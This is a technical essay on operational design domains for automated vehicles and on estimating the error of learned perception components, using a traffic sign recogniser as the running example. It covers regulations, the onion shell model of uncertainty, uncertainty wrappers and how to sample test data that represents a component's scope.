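# Operational design domains and scope compliance for learned perception in automated driving

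## What an operational design domain is, and why learned perception complicates it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of road, location, weather, light and traffic conditions in which the makers of an automated driving system intend it to drive. The concept presupposes that every such system has limits and that its makers can write them down. According to the text of UN Regulation No. 171 on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system can manage every driving situation reasonably expected within its ODD without further input from the driver, which is why only such a system, and not driver assistance, may let the driver disengage.

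The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, the engineering association SAE International's standard vocabulary for driving automation. The definition covers limits of environment, geography and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, starts from that definition in its principles for describing ODDs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, uses nearly the same wording.

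PAS 1883, published by the British standards body BSI in 2020, and the international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, both group the conditions in a specification under three headings: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery means the fixed surroundings, such as road types, junctions, tunnels and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, smoke or dust in the air, and light. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle's own motion, especially its speed. Whoever writes the specification also has to decide whether anything the text doesn't mention, such as tram tracks, is inside or outside the domain.

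For an invented robotaxi service in a German city, a short ODD might look like this, with everything unlisted counting as outside.

| Condition | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|
| Area | A mapped district of 80 km² |
| Roads | Paved streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, tram crossings included |
| Lane markings | Visible on at least one side of the lane |
| Rain and snow | Rain up to 5 mm per hour; no snow or ice on the road |
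| Fog | Visibility of 150 m or more |
| Light | Daylight, or night with working street lamps |
| Traffic | Cars, lorries, trams, cyclists and pedestrians; roadworks that appear on the operator's map |

### What the rules require at the boundary

The EU rules let the manufacturer set the boundaries of the ODD but require the system to be able to recognise precipitation, time of day, light intensity, fog, road and lane markings, road category and, where it applies, geographical area. The system must check whether the conditions for switching on are met, detect and respond when one of them fails, and anticipate exits from the ODD. When it reaches the boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping the vehicle in the safest possible place, and warn any on-board or remote operator. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², a rate that stops a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h in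 about 24 metres. The vehicle may move off again only after self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment of March 2026, left those duties unchanged and added technical rules for automated valet parking. Under one rule, a vehicle that only appears to leave its ODD, for instance because its position estimate was briefly wrong, may continue its trip if the system then confirms that it is within bounds. The rule allows for the fact that checking an ODD is itself a measurement and can be wrong.

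The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers the narrower case of systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The original version has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. Because a driver is still in the seat, the system first responds to an exit from its domain with a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, the system must issue the demand when it detects the event. If the driver does not respond, the system begins its own stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand unless there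 is a severe failure.

The system must keep driving during those ten seconds, though it may slow down. At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in that time, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. If heavy rain prompted the demand, the perception software must keep working in rain that is outside the operational design domain.

The newest text is UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems generally. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News (2026) had expected it to enter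 into force in roughly a month.

The UN regulation and a parallel global technical regulation apply to features that perform the entire driving task within a defined ODD (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The March draft of the global regulation required the manufacturer's ODD description to cover geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and the traffic context (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Under a proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, expanding into a new area within the existing bounds might not require a change to the ODD. Different traffic laws or driving behaviour there would still require an amendment to the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. The streets that the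 cameras see can therefore change without any change to the written ODD.

### A component without a full specification

Perception is the part of the system that turns camera images, radar echoes and laser scans into a description of the surroundings. Much of it consists of learned components, which are pieces of software whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. For example, a traffic sign recogniser receives a camera image of a sign and returns its type, such as stop, give way or speed limit 30.

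*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018), a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, explains how a learned component differs from ordinary software. Engineers define what ordinary software does by writing code or models, whereas an algorithm generalises a learned component's behaviour from a sample of data. Engineers can therefore specify the expected behaviour only in part, and they cannot assure that the component will follow it in every case. Inspecting the trained model helps little, because its internal structure rarely follows human intuition.

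The specification is more incomplete than it may seem. German law fixes the shape, colours and lettering of a stop sign, but no document specifies which arrays of pixel values are pictures of one, seen from forty metres in drizzle with a branch across one corner. Nor could anyone work through all the cases, since a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels per colour, can take about 10^7398 different forms. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a study of runway detection for landing aircraft, engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot specify the operating domain well. If that is right, more careful documentation will not close the gap in the specification.

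What engineers have in place of a specification is a test. They collect images, have people label them with the correct sign, run the recogniser and count the errors. Write *X* for an image drawn at random from some population of situations, *Y* for the true sign and *f*(*X*) for the recogniser's output. The test then estimates

*p* = P(*f*(*X*) ≠ *Y*),

and this probability has no value until someone says which population *X* comes from. Kläs gives an example of such a population: all valid traffic signs erected in Germany, as passenger cars perceived them in 2016. It has a place, a period and a subject matter. The population for which engineers built and tested a component is its target application scope, the component's counterpart of the ODD.

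A sign recogniser's overall error rate depends on the mix of signs it encounters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of the test images show permanent signs, on which the recogniser errs 0.3% of the time, and 5% show temporary signs at roadworks, on which it errs 4.3% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 4.3% = 0.5%. In a district where half the signs are temporary, the overall rate rises to 2.3%, although the rate for each kind of sign is unchanged. Engineers could have calculated that figure from the test results. They could not do so for a third kind of sign that was missing from the test images, because the results are consistent with any error rate on it from 0% to 100%.

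### Inside the ODD, outside the test

Suppose the robotaxi from the table is driving through its mapped district on a dry afternoon, with every condition in its ODD met. It passes a sign that the authorities introduced after the engineers had collected their test images. Such changes are common. Kläs counts more than 40 traffic signs that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew in 2017 alone. A recogniser that classified every 2016 sign correctly would have encountered these changes within a year, on the same streets and in the same weather.

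The recogniser still returns an answer. A typical classifier computes one number, *z*, for each sign type it knows and converts these into scores that add up to one:

score of type *i* = exp(*z_i*) / (sum of exp(*z_j*) over all known types *j*).

If a sign classifier gives three known types values of 6, 2 and 1, softmax converts the first value to a score of about 98%. Values of −4, −8 and −9 give the same scores, because the scores depend only on the differences between the values. The scores must add up to one even if the sign fits every known type badly, so a new sign can be labelled "speed limit 30" with a score of 98%. Dario and colleagues note that deep neural networks are often excessively confident when they are wrong.

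An unfamiliar input does not always produce an error. In Kläs's other example, the German recogniser is used on roads in the United States. An American stop sign is a red octagon with the word STOP on it, much like a German one, and the recogniser may well get it right. It seems unlikely to read an American speed limit sign correctly, because that sign is a white rectangle where the German one is a red ring. Both signs are outside the scope of the test, so the engineers no longer have evidence about the error rate for either. Dario and colleagues also point out that a model can succeed on inputs unlike its training data and fail on inputs that resemble it.

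Checking the ODD more carefully would not catch the new sign. A rain sensor, a clock, a camera or a map can establish the conditions in the EU list, but a street can satisfy all of them and still contain something unlike anything in the recogniser's training data. As Dario and colleagues put it, the boundaries of the ODD do not always line up with the boundaries of the data that matter to the model. The European Commission's 2022 regulation counts false and missed detections among the hazards that a manufacturer must address, and it requires processes to keep the system safe over its lifetime as new traffic scenarios appear. But its rules on ODD boundaries prescribe no method for a vehicle to detect that one of its components is receiving inputs unlike its training data.

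It would be difficult to repair the ODD by adding a row that reads "only signs of the types in the test set", because the vehicle would need a reliable way to recognise which signs those are, and recognising signs is the job of the component in question.

### Uncertainty as the probability of a failure

Engineers therefore want a number to go with each answer. In this field, uncertainty means the probability that a given output is wrong in a stated way:

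*u* = P(failure *F* | what is known about the current situation).

The uncertainty depends on the choice of *F*. Suppose the recogniser returned "speed limit 50" on 1,000 comparable occasions and was wrong on 20 of them. The true limit was higher on 16 of those 20 and lower on 4. The uncertainty is 2% if *F* is "wrong sign type", but 0.4% if *F* is "reported limit above the true one", the error that makes the car drive too fast. An uncertainty figure is nearly useless in a safety argument unless the failure is stated.

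Such a figure also can't be checked on a single case. If the estimate was 2% and the output was wrong, the estimate may still have been good. Kläs points out that you need a set of outputs to check whether the estimates match the errors that occurred. He attributes the uncertainty to the model, the quality of the input, and use outside the intended scope.

Testing before release and monitoring at runtime both bear on this probability, but they use different information. Testing compares outputs with known correct answers and gives an average over a population. Those answers are not available on the road. Dario and colleagues describe a runtime monitor as observing a component's inputs, states and outputs during operation, with the ability to trigger a countermeasure when something looks wrong. Engineers have long built such monitors, and they work well where instruments can measure the relevant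 states and experts can write the hazard down as a rule, such as a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. For a component that interprets images, there is often no simpler, independent way to obtain the same information, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs.

A runtime monitor is useful because it can distinguish the outputs that are more likely to be wrong. An error rate of 0.5% means about two misread signs a day for a robotaxi that passes 400, but the test result doesn't show which two they will be. Suppose a monitor assigns an uncertainty of 0.1% to 384 of those outputs and 10% to the other 16. The expected number of errors is still about two, but the vehicle can now slow down or consult its map on those 16 occasions and drive normally on the rest. Both uncertainty values are based on signs from a particular country and period, so they are unsupported for signs from outside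 that population. The monitor therefore also has to estimate how likely the current input is to come from that population.

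## Three sources of error: the model, the quality of the input, and use outside the intended scope

Suppose the robotaxi's recogniser outputs "speed limit 80" for a sign that reads 30. The model may have confused the two digits in a sharp image, rain on the lens may have blurred the 3, or the sign may be of a type that no test image showed. The output is the same in each case, but each cause needs a different fix, and the engineers could have learned about only the first two from testing.

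Kläs and Vollmer proposed sorting errors by these three causes in 2018. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, call this classification the onion shell model. The learned model's own error is at the core, error from poor input forms the next layer, and error from use outside the intended scope forms the outermost layer. The uncertainty wrapper is based on this classification. It is software around an unchanged model that adds to each output an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong.

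### What each layer covers

Model performance uncertainty is the error that remains on good images from inside the scope. Engineers measure it by testing the component and reduce it by improving the model. Kläs divides this error into bias, variance and an irreducible part that no change to the model can remove. A model with high bias is too simple for its task, while one with high variance depends too much on its particular training images. More training images reduce variance. A more complex model has less bias but more variance, so engineers must balance the two.

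Input quality uncertainty is the additional error that comes from poor images, such as those taken in rain, against the sun or through a dirty lens. If a recogniser misreads 0.3% of signs in clear images and 1.5% in rainy ones, poor input quality accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the error in rain. Engineers estimate this additional error by modelling how the error rate changes with the conditions (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023, *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*). Bad conditions can be rare in a representative sample, so researchers often add them artificially. Groß, Kläs and colleagues simulated nine defects in pictures of German signs, including haze, darkness, motion blur and a steamed-up lens (2023, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*).

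Scope compliance uncertainty is the probability that the model is being used outside its target application scope, where its error rate is unknown. More testing inside the scope does not lower this probability. Engineers have to monitor it during operation by comparing known properties, such as position and date, with the limits of the scope. For limits that nobody thought of at design time, Kläs suggests novelty detection, a family of methods that flag inputs unlike earlier ones.

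Data collected only within the intended scope cannot show how much error comes from use outside it. Jöckel and colleagues built wrappers for software that sorts blood cells by type, using samples from 100 healthy donors. They left out the scope check because every sample came from the intended scope, but suggested that such a check could use the patient's age and gender. The probability of being out of scope was therefore zero in their study, but it might not be zero in a hospital, where some samples come from people who are ill.

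The names of the layers have changed over time. Kläs's 2018 overview uses "model fit", "data quality" and "scope compliance", and *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) keeps those names in its mathematical account of the wrapper. Most later papers use "input quality" instead of "data quality", although Fraunhofer IESE's web page for prospective clients, *Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the older term. "Input quality" is clearer because "data quality" can also mean the quality of the test data, as it does in the discussion of wrongly labelled test images in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022). That paper also treats "ODD" as another name for the target application scope, which hides the difference between the vehicle's conditions and the component's. "Model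 performance" is a plainer name for model fit because it describes what a test measures.

### Concept drift

The German sign changes of 2017 are an example of what Kläs calls concept drift, a change over time in the relationship between an input and its correct output. He considers drift unavoidable in the long run for any sufficiently complex task that does not depend only on stable physical laws, because test data can only come from the past.

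Changes to traffic signs can cause two different problems. If the authorities give an existing sign a new meaning, the same image has a new correct answer. If they introduce a new design, the camera records a kind of image that the test never included. Kläs and colleagues add slower changes in the scene around the sign, such as new types of buildings and road users. In all these cases the old test result becomes less reliable, and the probability that the model is being used out of scope grows with the time since the engineers collected their test images.

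The date is easy to leave out of a scope. In their worked example, Kläs and colleagues describe the scope only as public streets in Germany, yet they count a redesigned German stop sign as a scope problem. That is consistent only if the scope is implicitly limited to German streets as they were at the time of testing.

Engineers can try to detect drift, or adapt to it by retraining the model or combining several models trained on data from different periods. A retrained recogniser still needs to be tested on recent images before anyone can extend its scope to a later date.

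### Combining the layers into one bound

The wrapper has to turn all this into a single number. Let *p* be the probability that the current input is outside the scope. By the law of total probability,

P(fail) = P(fail | in scope) × (1 − *p*) + P(fail | out of scope) × *p*.

Engineers can use test data to find an upper bound, *u*, on P(fail | in scope). They compute *u* separately for different conditions, such as dry weather and rain, so it covers both model performance and input quality. They estimate *p* from measured conditions such as the vehicle's position.

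That leaves P(fail | out of scope). Infinitely many inputs lie outside the scope, and Kläs and colleagues argue that nobody can reasonably test a component on a representative sample of them. They therefore set this probability to 1, as Kläs and Sembach had done in 2019. In other words, they assume that every output outside the scope is wrong. The equation then becomes an upper bound:

P(fail) ≤ *u*(1 − *p*) + *p* = 1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*).

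On the right, 1 − *p* is the probability that the input is in scope, and 1 − *u* is the lowest probability that the component is correct on such an input. Multiplying the two does not require independence, because *u* already applies only to inputs in scope. The bound rises with both *u* and *p*, so it remains valid if engineers overestimate either, but may fail if they underestimate one. The last step in the 2022 paper mistakenly gives 1 − *u*(1 − *p*) in this notation. With *u* = 0.2% and *p* = 0, this yields 99.8% instead of 0.2%.

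The worst-case assumption is too pessimistic for some inputs, such as the American stop sign that looks much like a German one. Suppose that *u* is correct at 0.2%, that *p* is 1%, and that the recogniser errs on 40% of inputs outside its scope. The true probability of failure is then about 0.6%, while the bound is about 1.2%. The excess is (1 − 0.4) × 1%. It can never be larger than *p*, so it is small as long as the vehicle is almost certainly in scope.

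An engineer might prefer a milder assumption, say 50%, but would have no data to support it. Testing on American signs would establish the error rate for those signs, and the engineer could then add the United States to the scope, but anything still outside the scope would remain untested.

### One sign in three situations

In the Fraunhofer poster *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel apply the wrapper in three situations where the recogniser gives the same output, a speed limit of 50. The wrapper also receives the vehicle's coordinates and a rain sensor reading. The target application scope is Germany. At a confidence level of, for example, 99.99%, a bound computed this way would hold for 99.99% of the calibration samples that engineers might have drawn.

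| Coordinates | Rain | Bound on the poster | Values of *p* and *u* that would give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | None | Below 100% | *p* = 1, any *u* |
| Mannheim, Germany | None | Below 0.2% | *p* = 0, *u* = 0.2% |
| Mannheim, Germany | 7 mm per hour | Below 1.7% | *p* = 0, *u* = 1.7% |

In New York the factor 1 − *p* is zero, so the bound is 100% however good the image is. The recogniser may still read the sign correctly, but no probability can exceed 100%, so the bound gives no information about the output, and the rest of the system should not rely on that output. The rain in Germany changes *u* but not *p*, and *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (2021), a book chapter that presents the same cases, attributes the moderate figure there to a harder recognition task.

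The German rows assume that every sign in Germany is within scope. If 1% of German signs were of types missing from the test, *p* would be 1% on a German road, and the bound would rise from 0.2% to 1.2% in dry weather and from 1.7% to 2.7% in rain. Scope would then account for most of the dry-weather bound, so improving the recogniser further would hardly lower it.

A wrong description of the scope has a similar effect. If the engineers define the scope as "Germany, all year" but collected their test images only in summer, a sign half covered in snow counts as in scope. The wrapper then sets *p* to 0 and uses a *u* that they computed from images without snow.

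### Comparison with aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on risk analysis in engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) otherwise. In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually concerns the parameters of the trained model, and more training data would reduce it (*Machine Learning*, 2025).

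The two divisions cut across each other, as some reasons for misreading a sign show.

| Reason for the error | Layer of the onion shell model | Aleatoric or epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training images of a rare sign | Model performance | Epistemic |
| Two signs that look identical at the camera's normal resolution | Model performance | Aleatoric |
| Mud over one digit | Input quality | Aleatoric |
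| Rain, when few training images showed rain | Input quality | Epistemic |
| A sign introduced after the test | Scope compliance | Epistemic |

If an error is epistemic, more data might help engineers reduce it, but the vehicle can't use that classification to determine whether the test result still applies. Rare signs and new signs both pose epistemic problems. If engineers tested a rare sign, they know its error rate, which may be high, but they have no error rate for a new sign.

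Whether uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the model's input. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two classes of data points that overlap when a model uses a single feature. Adding a second feature separates the classes, so aleatoric uncertainty falls. But it also spreads the points more thinly over a larger space, so epistemic uncertainty rises. Similarly, mud over a digit on a speed-limit sign causes irreducible uncertainty for a recogniser that uses one image, but the vehicle could still look up the limit on a map.

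In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual discussion of these two terms is incoherent. Two terms are too few for everything researchers want to discuss: a model's uncertainty, how far more data would reduce it, how well the model performs, and how much the data vary. For epistemic uncertainty alone, they find definitions based on density, information and variance. They propose starting from a decision and the loss that follows from a bad one, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available choice.

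If the loss is 1 for a stated failure and 0 otherwise, that expected loss is the probability of the failure, which is close to what a wrapper reports. But Bickford Smith and colleagues take the expectation over the model's own beliefs, which they stress need not match reality, while the wrapper's figure comes from errors that engineers counted on test data.

Some researchers add a third category to the usual two types of uncertainty. The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) mentions distributional uncertainty, which arises when inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. Of the three, this is the closest to scope compliance.

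The German standards body DIN (2024) covers "sources and layers of uncertainty" in the main text of DIN SPEC 92005, its specification on uncertainty in machine learning, but leaves aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to an informative annex. This is only weak evidence that the wider field prefers the onion shell model because, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the institute helped to write the specification and Kläs was deputy chairman.

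### Where does dense fog belong?

Dense fog degrades images, which suggests an input quality problem. It may also be a scope problem, if nobody built or tested the component for dense fog. The presence of fog alone does not establish the source of an error.

Published studies tend to define the scope broadly. Gerber and colleagues studied a pedestrian detector whose scope was a car in a German urban environment, in a wide variety of weather, with pedestrians up to 25 metres away. They recorded the intensity of fog in their simulator as one of several conditions that might affect the detector, so fog counted as an input quality issue. Distance affected both input quality and whether the input was in scope. A pedestrian at 24 metres was a harder input than one at 10 metres, and one at 26 metres was out of scope, although it would have looked almost the same as the one at 24.

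An invented example shows how moving the boundary of the intended scope affects the error. Suppose the robotaxi's recogniser encounters 10,000 signs, 200 of them in dense fog. It misreads 0.5% of the 9,800 signs outside the fog (49 errors) and 20% of the signs in fog (40 errors). Assume that the engineers know these rates exactly and that the vehicle always detects fog.

| | Fog inside the scope | Fog outside the scope |
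|---|---|---|
| Average in-scope error *u* | 0.89% | 0.5% |
| Share out of scope *p* | 0% | 2% |
| Bound on the overall error | 0.89% | 2.49% |
| Errors that actually occur | 89 | 89 |

Moving fog out of the scope lowers the recogniser's in-scope error from 0.89% to 0.5%, but does not change its behaviour on the road. The bound on the overall error almost triples because the formula now treats all 200 foggy signs as misread, instead of counting the 40 actual errors in *u*.

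With the narrower scope, however, the engineers don't have to collect enough representative foggy images to establish the 20%, which may be hard. They do need a reliable way to detect fog. If the vehicle fails to detect a fog bank, the wrapper reports 0.5% for signs that the recogniser misreads one time in five. Including fog in the scope doesn't fully remove this risk, because a wrapper that fails to detect the fog will still pick the wrong *u*.

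The onion shell model, which Fraunhofer IESE presents as a practical classification, seems useful because each layer calls for different work. An engineer can still move an error from one layer to another by editing a sentence. The aleatoric and epistemic labels have the same weakness, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also defend those labels on practical grounds. Engineers can address poor model performance with better training or a better model. For poor input quality, they can fit a lens heater or a better camera, and the vehicle can slow down and take more images before it decides. Outside the scope, the vehicle has to stop relying on the component, at least until engineers have extended the scope with new data and a new test.

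Engineers need to decide whether fog is within the scope before they collect their test images. If it is, they have to test the recogniser in fog; otherwise, they have to build a check for it. If the scope description doesn't mention fog, they may do neither, and the vehicle will then drive into fog with an error bound computed for clear air.

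## Writing down the scope of a perception component

Engineers have to write a scope statement for each learned component, and one line of it says whether fog is included. They start from the vehicle's operational design domain and define the population of inputs that the component will receive. Then they list the conditions that vary within that population, decide which of them the vehicle can measure, and draw a test sample. The example here is a recogniser for "valid traffic signs on public roads in Germany, seen from a passenger car", which a supplier might sell to the operator of the robotaxi.

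### From the vehicle's conditions to the component's inputs

Another component, the detector, finds something that looks like a sign and passes only a small cropped image of it to the recogniser. The ODD's row on lane markings is therefore irrelevant to the recogniser, and traffic matters mainly because a lorry can hide a sign. The camera's height and lens matter a great deal, although the robotaxi's ODD doesn't mention them.

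Kläs specified a place, a period and a subject matter for the population of German signs. The supplier's description gives the place (Germany) and the subject matter (valid signs seen from a passenger car) but not the period, so the engineers should add one, such as "as of 2026". "Passenger car" excludes the higher viewpoint of a lorry's cab, and "public roads" excludes factory yards and private car parks, where owners may put up signs of their own design.

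"Valid" is harder to define. Road workers sometimes cross out a speed limit with tape, and some lorries carry speed stickers that look like signs. Neither is a valid traffic sign, but the detector may pass both on. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the pre-processing or the wider architecture to ensure that a learned component receives only inputs consistent with its defined input space. If nothing upstream can filter out the crossed-out signs and the stickers, the engineers have to include them in the population, with "no valid sign" as the correct answer.

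The population also depends on the failure in question. If the failure is a missed stop sign, Kläs and colleagues need to test only images that show a stop sign, because no other image can produce that failure. The engineers must also decide whether to count errors per image or per sign. A car takes dozens of images as it approaches one sign, so the two rates can differ.

The engineers must also state the proportions of different inputs within the population, because the overall error rate depends on them. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes two testers of software that tells cats from dogs. One picks mostly cats and measures an accuracy of 94%, and the other picks mostly dogs and measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of cats to dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

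The supplier's recogniser has the same problem on a larger scale. Every valid sign in the robotaxi's 80 km² is in scope, but the supplier's average error rate also covers motorways and mountain villages that the robotaxi never visits. To get an error rate for the district, the operator needs the results broken down by kind of sign and road.

### Choosing what to measure

*Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* (Jöckel and Kläs, 2019) presents a framework for testing sign recognisers that groups the causes of poor images by whether they lie in the sign, its surroundings or the camera. A sign can be dirty, bent, faded or covered in stickers. Causes in the surroundings include rain, haze, shadows and low sun, while motion blur, a steamed-up lens and compression errors come from the camera. Data from sensors that a car already has can indicate some of these conditions, as a plausible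 worksheet for the recogniser shows.

| Condition | What the vehicle can measure | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Satellite position | Scope |
| Date | Clock | Scope |
| Sign type covered by the test | Nothing directly | Scope, but unchecked |
| Rain | Rain sensor | Input quality |
| Darkness | Brightness sensor | Input quality |
| Distance to the sign | Size of the sign in the image | Input quality |
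| Motion blur | Vehicle speed, as a rough guide | Input quality |
| Dirt or stickers on the sign | Nothing directly | Part of the average error |

The wrapper uses the measured conditions as quality factors, to judge input quality, and as scope factors, to judge whether the input is in scope. Stickers on signs, an unmeasured quality factor, do little harm to the error estimate if they are as common in the test sample as on the road, because the average already includes the errors they cause. But the average does not include errors on an untested sign type, which is an unmeasured scope factor, and the vehicle has no sensor to detect it.

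### The gap between words and pixels

ODD attributes are words and thresholds, such as "rain up to 5 mm per hour", while a network computes with pixel values. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe how they translated an ODD into a description of images for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their system-level ODD is unusually exact, consisting of ranges for six numbers, including a distance from the runway of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees either way. Yet their first translation for the detector was the infinite set of all images that a camera could capture during a landing, which they call unexploitable.

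They then made it usable in stages. They use geometry to convert the aircraft's position and attitude into the possible positions of the runway in the image. They express weather as ranges of contrast and brightness, with a distribution that may differ between airports such as Toulouse and Montreal. Experts list the visual features that a detector should rely on, such as the runway's outline and markings, and those that should make no difference, such as the colour of the surrounding vegetation. If the model uses the vegetation, Cappi and colleagues treat that as a bias to remove.

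Describing a condition only by its effect on contrast loses information. Mist and a greasy lens can lower contrast by the same amount but blur an image differently, and a network may cope with one and not the other. An ODD can also omit an influence entirely. In the real landing footage, the runway tended to appear towards the bottom right of the image, apparently because of where people had mounted their cameras in the cockpit, but the ODD did not cover this.

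More detailed vocabularies help, but they can still leave out differences between traffic signs. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) extended part of the ISO 34503 taxonomy to 232 visual concepts to test whether general-purpose vision-language models could recognise them on board. Only 27 of these concern traffic signs, whereas *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) generated images of 211 German sign types. Even a full list of types would omit the pictogram, which varies between countries where the sign has the same meaning. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) studied this variation using 252,000 generated images for each of three designs: the current Austrian pictograms, proposed new Austrian ones and the German ones.

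Dario and colleagues distinguish three sets of images: those that comply with the ODD, those that resemble the training data, and those on which the model is accurate enough. They draw the training data's region inside the ODD because engineers usually collect data to represent an ODD, but they note that the two are unrelated in theory. When a domain can't be fully specified, the test sample has to define the rest. An error rate for "traffic signs in Germany" then applies to whatever the process that produced the sample would produce.

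### Drawing a sample that represents the scope

In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) ask that test data be unused during development, represent the intended scope and have correct labels. To represent the intended scope, *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) requires operating conditions to appear in the proportions expected in use. The capture equipment and process should also be as close as possible to those in operation.

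The same standard wants every operational situation to be sufficiently represented, and that can conflict with realistic proportions. Suppose snow covers part of the sign in 0.2% of encounters. A proportional sample of 10,000 signs then contains about 20 snowy ones, too few to say much about them. Stratified sampling, one of the methods that Kläs lists, gets round this by sampling each group separately. With invented numbers, the engineers might test 10,000 ordinary signs and find 50 errors (0.5%), then test 1,000 snowy signs and find 200 errors (20%). The raw average is 250 out of 11,000, or 2.3%. Weighted by how often each group occurs, it is

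0.998 × 0.5% + 0.002 × 20% ≈ 0.54%.

Wiesbrock objects on similar grounds to combinatorial testing, which picks a small set of tests that covers, for instance, every pair of conditions. This exposes untried combinations but does not weight them by how often they occur, so the results do not yield an error rate for the road. For automated trains, Wiesbrock instead has engineers state how often each condition occurs and how it depends on the others, and an algorithm computes the joint distribution from which to draw tests.

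If the team can't photograph the 1,000 snowy signs it needs, it can narrow the scope or generate the images. Cappi and colleagues first restricted their aircraft system's ODD to clear daylight without clouds or precipitation, because their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic nights. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which could show weather, and the restriction became unnecessary.

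Fraunhofer IESE made the images with a framework by Jöckel and Kläs, which samples a realistic setting and then alters a photograph to match. For example, it might sample a time from statistics on when people drive, then a location from a road map, then the weather for that place and time. Sampling these together prevents unrealistic combinations, such as snow in July. The setting determines which defects are added to the photograph and how severe they are. The framework also simulates readings from sensors such as a rain sensor, including their typical errors, so engineers can use the images to build a wrapper that relies on those sensors.

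In *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software*, Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández explain how they simulate the defects. For dirt, the software blends the photograph with two layers, one specifying how opaque the dirt is at each pixel and the other its colour. Random patterns keep the dirt from looking the same each time. Rain consists of streaks whose slant depends on the wind and the vehicle's direction. The defects also affect one another, so steam on the lens looks darker at night and dirt on a sign weakens the reflection of the headlights.

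Groß and colleagues applied a slightly modified version to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public set of photographs without weather data. They used historical records from Germany's weather service and street locations from OpenStreetMap to generate 2.7 million settings for their nine simulated defects. The photographs form 1,307 series, each showing one physical sign as the car approaches. They set aside 392 series for testing and gave each 28 randomly chosen settings, which produced 329,280 images before they shortened the series. The weather varies far more in this sample than the signs do, since there are only 392 signs, so the number of images overstates how much evidence the sample contains about German signs.

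The benchmark also dates from 2011 and covers 43 sign types, so adding rain to its images does not make it a sample of all signs valid in Germany today. Generated signs can fill some of that gap. The 211 types that Sielemann and colleagues rendered include rare ones published in 2020.

Synthetic defects also have limits. Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández could not yet simulate bent or broken signs, or signs behind a branch, and they had to estimate a sign's distance from its size in the image. The framework lists snow, graffiti and faded paint as possible defects, but they are not among the nine that Groß and colleagues simulated. Jöckel and Kläs also left open how strong the artificial rain must be to match, for example, 4 mm of real rainfall. If it is too weak, the test will overstate how well the recogniser works in rain. The framework can only add defects that somebody has thought of,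 so it helps with rare conditions but hardly at all with unknown ones.

### Deriving the scope from data

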